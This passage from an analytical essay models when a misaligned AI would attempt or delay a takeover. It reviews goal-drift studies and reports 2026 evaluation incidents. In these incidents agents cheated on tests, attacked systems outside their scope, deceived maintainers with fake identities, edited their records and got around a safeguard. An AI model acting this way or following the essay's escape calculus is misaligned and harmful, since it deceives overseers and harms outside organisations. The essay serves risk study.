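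Success could fall much further on work where a single mistake ends the attempt. METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools, but an agent can't adapt to a mistake that has already ended the attempt. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes would have a horizon of only 1 hour 12 minutes on work where it could repair none. If it repairs three in four, its horizon on that work would be three hours. METR's horizons therefore probably overstate how well an agent would do at such work, but nobody knows by how much.

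### Which harms need only one success

How much reliability matters also depends on the kind of harm. Some harms require only one success, and releasing a dangerous pathogen is the clearest example. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, presents biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. When one success is enough to cause the harm, the campaign formula directly gives the chance of disaster.

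Other harms build up over many successes, as with repeated fraud or a long series of small acts of sabotage. Suppose that people stop the AI only after a failure, so that it can continue after each success. The average number of successes before they stop it is

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)d}$$

This equals the chance that the campaign succeeds at least once. Making an already reliable agent more reliable changes little if the harm needs only one success, but if the harm accumulates, the total damage keeps growing with p.

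The table compares two agents, both with a d of 1 percent. The last row ignores d and allows no retries.

| | Agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time | Agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 50 percent | 99.8 percent |
| Average number of successes | 1 | 400 |
| Chance of ten successes in a row | effectively zero | 11 percent |

People may also be slower to notice harm that accumulates. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that investigators can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media algorithms have caused. They relate their concern about gradual harms to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" risks, such as an open AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, which slowly weaken society. They expect gradual harms to come mostly from people using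 AI for their own ends, and doubt that these harms would threaten human survival. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience, the ability to adapt to unexpected effects, in dealing with such diffuse risks.

A third kind of harm requires an AI to keep control or resources for a long time. An AI with a 99 percent chance of avoiding shutdown each day would have less than a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. If the daily chance were 99.9 percent, its chance of lasting a year would be 69 percent. METR's report on early 2026 fits this pattern, since agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not have protected a large one from a determined response.

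Copying could reduce the reliability that each agent needs. Suppose that every copy has a 60 percent chance of making another before people shut it down, and that both then face the same odds. A single copy and its descendants have a one in three chance of never dying out, and a group that starts with ten copies has a 98 percent chance. This assumes that people find the copies one at a time and that there is always room for more. A coordinated shutdown could remove all the copies at once, so METR's question about a high-priority effort is more informative than whether any one copy survives.

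The same event can belong to more than one of these classes. For example, an AI needs only one success to copy itself to an outside server. But if people can still find and delete the copy, the AI has to keep it running until it has done something they can't reverse.

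## Whether an AI would hold to a misaligned aim and when it would act on it

An AI that could complete a harmful project in 1 percent of attempts would be dangerous only if it kept the same aim throughout and was willing to try at those odds. Researchers have measured how well agents keep to goals that people give them, but whether an AI would choose to try is still mostly a matter of theory.

### Losing the aim as well as botching the work

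Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake at a constant hazard λ_w per hour of human work, and drops its aim at a constant hazard λ_a. If the two are independent, the chance that neither has happened by task length t is

$$e^{-(\lambda_w+\lambda_a)t}, \qquad \frac{1}{h}=\frac{1}{h_w}+\frac{1}{h_a}$$

where h_w is the half-life for the work, h_a is the half-life for the aim, and h is the half-life for both together. If h_w and h_a are both 12 hours, the combined half-life is six hours, and the agent's chance of completing a 24-hour project falls from 25 to 6 percent. If the aim has a half-life of 120 hours, the chance falls only to 22 percent.

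On long projects, losing the aim matters more if success at the work falls slowly with task length. On the log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes 14 percent of 120-hour projects. If the chance that it still held its aim halved every 12 hours, its chance of both keeping the aim and completing such a project would be about one in 7,500.

METR's scores already reflect some of the tendency of agents to lose track of their goals, because a run in which the agent forgets its assignment counts as a failure. But nobody assigns a misaligned aim, so no prompt reminds the agent of it, and the agent's instructions may conflict with it. On the other hand, if the aim came from training, every new run would start with it.

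### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look like steady pursuit of the wrong goal or like the disorganised behaviour of a person who is a "hot mess". Most of the researchers came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

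Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time.

The measure is easiest to understand for tests that a model either passes or fails, scored by squared error. If the model fails a test with probability f, the squared bias is f² and the variance is f(1 − f), which add up to f. Over many tests,

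$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum f(1-f)}{\sum f}$$

An agent has an error-incoherence of 0 if it always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest, and 0.5 if it passes each test half the time. Error-incoherence therefore measures much the same thing as the agreement between METR's repeated runs.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, generally running each question at least 30 times. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety-related behaviour such as accepting shutdown. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run.

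Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain part of this. To check, the researchers split the runs of each question at the median amount of reasoning, and the runs of each software task at the median number of actions. The longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, errors on easy questions became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

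On the science questions, averaging 32 of o4-mini's answers cut the variance to about 1/32 of its original value and left the bias unchanged. If half of the original error came from variance, this would lower error-incoherence from 50 to 3 percent. As the researchers point out, an agent acting in the world usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo them.

"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that advanced AIs may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The paper makes an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which it says could come to dominate the errors of very capable models.

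### Objections to the study

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the main published criticism of the study, accepts that the study could fairly have reported that errors become less consistent on longer tasks. It objects to the word "incoherence" because it suggests an inability to pursue goals. The study's measure would rate a very capable model as highly incoherent if its rare errors were random, and a broken model as perfectly coherent if it always gave the same answer.

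The critic also disputes the emphasis on model size. In another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors in the hardest group. The small models in the imitation experiment failed because they lacked ability, so the critic sees no reason to treat their bias as evidence about misaligned goals.

One of the researchers agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of task length their most robust finding and say the relationship with model intelligence is inconsistent.

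The critic says the study assumes that AIs don't deliberately hide their aims. This is partly unfair, since an AI that always pursued the same unwanted outcome would show up as bias. But the measure would miss an AI that did so rarely. If an AI behaves well in 99 of every 100 runs and pursues the same misaligned aim in the rest, its error-incoherence is 99 percent. The measure would also miss an AI that behaved well whenever it was too weak to succeed.

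Random failure is also less reassuring when an AI can try again, because retrying helps more when errors vary from run to run than when the AI fails the same way each time.

### How well agents keep to a goal

Other experiments measure directly whether an agent keeps to its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run) set the agent's goal, which was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

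The researchers ran each version 20 times and compared the agent's investments with those it made without pressure. The drift score was 0.2 if the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal fell from 80 to 60 percent. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain statement of the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 with the emissions goal. Firmly telling the agent that this was its only goal greatly reduced drift.

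In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue profit for a while as a means to its emissions goal, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, some with profit phases of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell all of its old holdings. If the runs were independent, the rule of 3/p puts its chance of such drift in this setting below about 1.3 percent per run.

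Arike and colleagues found that distance from the original instructions was not the main cause of drift. Most models drifted much less when the detour was replaced with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. When the agent's earlier replies were replaced with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

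Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the pressure test with a profit goal and a firm prompt, and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the fund experiments. An agent that inherits another's records may therefore also inherit its aim. This could help a misaligned aim spread between agents, or help people interrupt one.

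In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. An agent pursuing a misaligned aim would need this kind of persistence, although these models may simply not have noticed the change. Menon and colleagues also warn that goal drift currently limits the risk from deceptive AIs, so agents that hold to their goals better could be more dangerous if those goals are wrong.

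How long an aim lasts also depends on how well it fits the values a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a standing rule. One rule was to save time by not rechecking users' credentials before sensitive operations, while comments in the code called for more security. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke it in all ten runs. It rarely broke the opposite rule, which favoured security. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 seldom broke either rule.

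GPT-5 mini drifted from its instructions towards something its training had favoured. An aim that came from training might also outlast an instruction, and a developer couldn't count on drift to remove it. None of these experiments measured such an aim directly, because the researchers supplied the goals in prompts.

Runs can also fail without the agent drifting towards another goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes results from Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to how full the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once) was. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that when software shortens an agent's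 records to save space, it may drop safety rules that haven't come up recently. The agent would then still have its task, but without those rules limiting how it does it.

### The odds at which an AI would try

An AI that keeps its aim still has to choose whether to act on it. Suppose that it values success at S, failure at F and not acting at N, with S above F. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average, so the AI should try when this is more than N:

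$$p > \frac{N-F}{S-F}$$

Only the position of N between F and S matters. With S at 100 and F at 0, the thresholds are:

| Value of not acting (N) | The AI tries if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 90 | 90 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent |

An AI that is nearly satisfied with its situation would need to be very reliable before it took the risk. An AI that expects almost nothing from behaving well would try with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. If failing would leave it no worse off than not acting, any chance of success is worth taking, so the threshold is zero. Harsher consequences for failure raise the threshold. With the value of not acting (N) at 10, lowering the value of failure (F) from 0 to −100 raises the threshold from 10 to 55 percent.

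Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models how the risk of shutdown affects an AI's choice between cooperating with people and seizing control. The AI earns one unit of reward per step and values each step 1 percent less than the one before. If it cooperates, people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down at each step, and its expected total is about 50 units. If it seizes control, it gets 99 units, minus any reward it loses in doing so. It therefore gains by seizing control if that loss is below about 49 units.

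Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If attempts could fail, and failure were worth nothing to the AI but had no other downside, the AI would need a 51 percent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. It would need 92 percent if the chance of shutdown were 0.1 percent per step, but only 9 percent if that chance were 10 percent. A policy of frequent shutdowns limits how long a misaligned AI can operate, but it also makes such an AI willing to accept worse odds.

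### Acting now or waiting

The threshold treats not acting as a single option, but an AI that doesn't act now could try later with better odds. Suppose its chance of success is 5 percent now and would be 60 percent later if nobody altered or replaced it first. Success is worth 100 (S = 100), and failure, alteration and replacement are each worth 0. If the AI has a 20 percent chance of surviving unaltered, waiting is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 100, or 12, and acting now is worth 5, so it waits. If its chance of surviving unaltered is 5 percent, waiting is worth only 3, so it acts now. The two options are worth the same when that chance is about 8.3 percent.

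An AI waiting for better odds could wait a long time. Raising its chance of success on a project of fixed length from 5 to 60 percent takes about two and a half doublings of the time horizon under the half-life model, and about six under the log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8. At one doubling every four months, that is ten months or two years, respectively. Most of this progress comes from new models, so an existing AI would have to gain better tools, more access or further training, or pass its aim on to a successor. For the aim to have a 20 percent chance of lasting two years, it would need about a 76 percent chance of surviving each four-month period.

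*Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that the danger of waiting could lead less capable AIs to try to seize power earlier than people would otherwise expect. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* adds that the choice depends on what the AI expects from its successors. If a later AI is likely to create a world that the current one values, the current one has more reason to lie low. In the example with a 5 percent chance of survival, if being replaced is worth 3 instead of 0, waiting is worth 5.9, so the AI waits.

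An AI might also try now and again later. If a failed attempt often goes unnoticed, trying now will often leave the later opportunity open. For the AI with a 20 percent chance of surviving, if a failure now has a 10 percent chance of getting it stopped, trying both times is worth about 15, compared with 12 for waiting. Waiting is better only if the chance that a failure gets it stopped is above about 39 percent. Good detection therefore makes early attempts less attractive, but it also gives a misaligned AI a reason to stay hidden until it is stronger.

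### Late danger or early warnings

Patient AIs would behave well while they were weak, so developers would see few attempts before the danger was serious. If an AI waited until it had a 60 percent chance of success, its first attempt would be more likely to succeed than to fail and warn developers. AIs that expected to be replaced would try early and mostly fail. At a 5 percent chance of success, there would be an average of 19 failures for every success. Those failures would warn developers, but 20 independent attempts at those odds have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one success.

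*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) centers on patient AIs, or "schemers", which perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model that is goal-directed, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and has gone through standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks. This conditional estimate was a rough personal one, made before today's agents existed.

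Carlsmith also discusses models that care only about reward within a single training episode. These models could fake good behaviour or even try to escape, especially if the episode were long. But they would gain nothing from success after the episode ended, so they would have little reason to wait for a better opportunity.

A developer could see both patterns at once. If it caught and retrained the impatient AIs, the remaining misaligned ones would tend to be patient. A fall in incidents could then mean either that the AIs had become safer or that they had become harder to catch.

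### Bargaining as an alternative

People could also try to give a misaligned AI a better alternative to acting. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers bargaining with misaligned AIs that have no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. With S at 100 and F at 0, an immediate attempt with a 1 percent chance of success is worth 1, so the AI should prefer any deal it values at more than 1. But waiting may be worth more, and the patient AI in the earlier example would want a deal worth at least 12. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects would improve drastically once it could fully automate AI research, which suggests offering deals before then.

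A deal works only if each side believes the other will keep it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) analyses why states sometimes fight when both would do better to settle. In a preventive war, a state that expects to become weaker attacks now because its rival can't credibly promise not to take advantage of the shift later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this kind of theory to AIs with broadly human abilities. Goldstein argues that shifts in power would make promises between people and AIs hard to trust, and that the two sides could misjudge each other because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

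An AI that expects people to replace it is in the position of the weakening state, and people who expect AIs to become much stronger are in a similar one. In a related result, Saklakov finds that peaceful cooperation is unstable if an AI has nothing to lose by seizing control, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first.

### AIs that misjudge their chances or don't calculate

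This assumes that the AI estimates its odds accurately, but current models often don't. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. With S at 1, F at −1 and N at 0, a model maximizing its average profit should accept a contract if its chance of success is above 50 percent. All of the models overestimated their chances. Their choices were roughly rational given those estimates, with some extra caution, so their bad choices came mainly from the overestimates.

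Some models learned from experience. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, which was the share it could complete, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an even larger error. After finishing its tasks, a Gemini model estimated its average chance of success at 77 percent, when the true rate was 22 percent. An AI that made this error and needed a 50 percent chance of success before acting would try when it should hold back. Such overconfidence would produce more early failures, and so more warnings, than the theory predicts for a well-informed AI.

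A generally unreliable AI could be more dangerous if it were better at judging which opportunities would work. Suppose only one opportunity in 100 would work, and the AI recognises 80 percent of the good ones but mistakes 5 percent of the bad ones for good. If it acted only on those it judged good, about 14 percent of its attempts would succeed, compared with 1 percent if it chose at random. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested predicted better than chance which programming tasks they would complete, but nobody knows how well models would judge opportunities to escape human control.

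An AI might also start on a misaligned aim without weighing the odds, for example by copying a pattern in its records. Deals and threats of punishment would then have little effect, and the AI would not wait until it was strong. If one run in 10,000 started this way, a million runs would produce about 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, at least one would probably succeed, even though no AI had judged those odds worth taking.

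## What evaluations and incidents show about rare long successes

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several real organisations during cybersecurity tests, although nobody had intended them to attack anything outside the tests. These incidents give some evidence of what happens when developers run agents very many times and a few runs go wrong. Earlier assessments of how dangerous an agent was had mostly measured how long a task it could complete without help instead.

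### The levels that evaluators have treated as dangerous

METR's risk assessments in 2025 relied mainly on task length. In August it judged that OpenAI could keep improving models like GPT-5 with very little chance of rogue replication or a more than tenfold speedup in AI research, unless progress departed sharply from the trend. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on that assessment. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

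In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger, because people would be working against a replicating AI and researchers would have to check an agent's work. METR thought that, at least in some areas, understanding and correcting an agent's code in detail probably takes people more than a tenth as long as writing it themselves. If they had to check everything that carefully, they couldn't work ten times as fast even if the agent wrote its code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need agents that people could leave almost unsupervised.

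That explains why 20 hours was too little, but not how much would be enough. METR also set no level for sabotage inside an AI company. It had assessed this risk for GPT-5, but then found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to include, and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation from the developer. This matters because METR accepts that sabotage could contribute to an AI takeover without either of the other dangers coming first. A saboteur might also need only one flaw to go unnoticed, which is a much lower standard than running an independent operation for months.

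By June 2026, METR could no longer get a usable horizon. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard software, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust and named no horizon at which the model would become dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

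Counting cheating as failure makes sense for ordinary work, but it makes less sense for an agent working against its developers, which has no reason to follow the rules of a task. An 11-hour horizon could therefore understate what such an agent can do. The 270-hour figure isn't the right one, though, because many of the flaws that an agent exploits in a test have no counterpart outside it.

METR still thought that limited capability did more than good alignment to protect people from a catastrophic loss of control. It was also reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which was fairly overt. METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal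 oversight.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic looked at the pace of progress instead of a time horizon. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the company appears to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. But in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Unreliable agents can evidently speed up research a good deal when people choose their tasks and discard their failures.

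OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity based on what the model had managed to do, citing one chain of exploits that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. An attacker can reuse a working exploit, so the number of attempts the model needed to find it may matter little. OpenAI identifies two routes to severe harm, misuse by people and unauthorized action by the model.

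A model can be dangerous by this standard and still fail at the hardest targets. The security company Irregular tested Astra on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither model solved any in the "Elite" tier.

### Success rates in simulated attacks

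The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often agents complete a long attack. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole attack.

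Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026 and, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*, in 6 of 10 in May. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs when AISI first tested it.

Ten runs are too few to show that Mythos Preview had improved. With nine successes in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes between the two months about 37 percent of the time. Both results are also consistent with METR's horizon of at least 16 hours for the model. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 42 percent of 20-hour tasks under a constant hazard, and 46 percent on the log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8.

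Doubling the success rate on such a long chain also takes only a small improvement at each step. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising the agent's chance of passing each step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would raise its chance of completing the attack from 30 to 60 percent. The conditions were forgiving, however, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so a failed step only delayed the agent.

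AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The range had automated protection on its machines and no planted route through the network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had solved it.

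| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the counts, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the times and costs. The hours are the agents' running time. Neither article gives the time a human would need for the task, so we can't place it on METR's scale. Even 12 successes in 12 runs don't quite establish 80 percent reliability, because at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as low as 78 percent.

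The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is more informative about rare success. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and results on this range went from failure on every attempt to success on every attempt. Versions in between might have succeeded occasionally, but anyone testing only the two released models would have seen no rare successes to warn them. Success on one particular target can rise very steeply between models even when success across many tasks falls slowly with task length.

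Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked recent security updates. AISI had meant the models to break into the network's external machines first, but a configuration error let them reach the protected internal systems directly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it didn't prove AI could evade a capable security team. AISI thinks better software around the models or larger budgets could improve on these results.

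### Attacks that nobody asked for

In those tests, the agents were attacking their assigned targets. In September 2026, AISI reported a simulation that measured something closer to misaligned pursuit. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (slipping malicious code into software that others rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

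At a success rate of 29.2 percent, nine independent runs would give a 95 percent chance of at least one completed attack. At 6.3 percent, it would take about 46 runs. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of runs, but the percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs each. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs and completed no attacks, its true success rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

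AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and Astra may have acted as it did because it noticed signs of a simulation. But it still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

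OpenAI, however, found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, Astra took a service's login details and used them to read private messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard.

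Both findings can be right. Astra's rate in OpenAI's simulation was about one flag per 1,600 tasks, while AISI recorded an attack in more than one run in four. The events are different, but a gap that large suggests the rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the situation. AISI also counted completed attacks, and a more capable agent would complete more of them even if it were no more willing to start one. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate generally, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation.

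Even at the lower rate, a million tasks like those in OpenAI's simulation would produce about 630 serious flags for Astra. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Incidents on the real internet

In three sets of tests, agents acted against real people or organisations:

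| Tests | Runs or agents involved | How long the activity lasted | How soon people noticed | What the agents were trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 10 of 122 runs | Three days across all runs | After up to three days | Solve the assigned challenge |
| OpenAI, July 2026 (Hugging Face) | About 700 of 1,200 agents | Three days | Disclosed within five days, traced to OpenAI within nine | Learn how the test would score them |
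| Anthropic, January to July 2026 | Seven runs | 10 to 34 hours of active work per run | After up to about seven months | Find the secret they had been assigned |

AISI and Anthropic don't say in their summaries how long these tasks would take a person. METR has observed that agents are typically several times faster than people, so a 34-hour run could correspond to days or weeks of human work, but that is only a guess. Agents can also spend many hours on approaches that a person would quickly abandon.

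AISI's *Incident Report* gives the clearest count of how many runs its incidents came from. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The overall rate of 8 percent would understate the risk from Mythos 5 and overstate it for most of the other models.

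In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

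AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluators stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The system that caught it was a general one that hadn't been set up to watch the test.

The agents were also not entirely independent. One left its account details and instructions in public for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Developers who treated such runs as independent would underestimate the risk.

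Agents coordinated much more extensively in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents responsible had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

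A participation rate of 58 percent is not rare, but the agents did not make 700 independent attempts. They shared information and took part in the same operation, so the number of agents is better evidence of how easily an idea spread than of how often one agent alone would have started an attack. The whole episode is closer to a single observation for estimating how often a lone agent would do so.

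Anthropic's incidents look much rarer. It has now described four, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target.

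Other cases come with even less information, and we can't turn them into a success rate without knowing how many comparable runs ended uneventfully. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files. In August, AISI and a second testing organisation disclosed that models had tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

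### Why the denominator changes the risk

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident elsewhere, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no more cases as severe, which lowers the rate to about one in 69 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model will attack a real system given the opportunity, because most of the transcripts probably offered none.

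The rate was very different in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate was about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to the real internet, because the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

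A simple formula helps relate the tiny rates to the large ones. Suppose that a developer makes N runs, a share o of them offer an opening to attack something real, an agent takes the opening with probability a, and its attack succeeds with probability s. The expected number of intrusions is

$$N \times o \times a \times s$$

If a developer makes a million runs, one run in 1,000 presents an opening, and 10 percent of attempts succeed, an agent that takes 80 percent of its openings would cause 80 intrusions. An agent that takes 30 percent would cause 30, but with 2.7 times as many runs it would also cause about 80. Both agents cause fewer than one intrusion per 10,000 runs, so a low overall rate is weak evidence of an agent's restraint.

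On this reading, Anthropic counted few incidents mainly because agents rarely had an opportunity to cause one. That makes ordinary precautions valuable, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also means that a low incident rate in testing would be a poor guide to the rate for an agent that people deliberately connected to the internet.

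### Whether the aims were the agents' own

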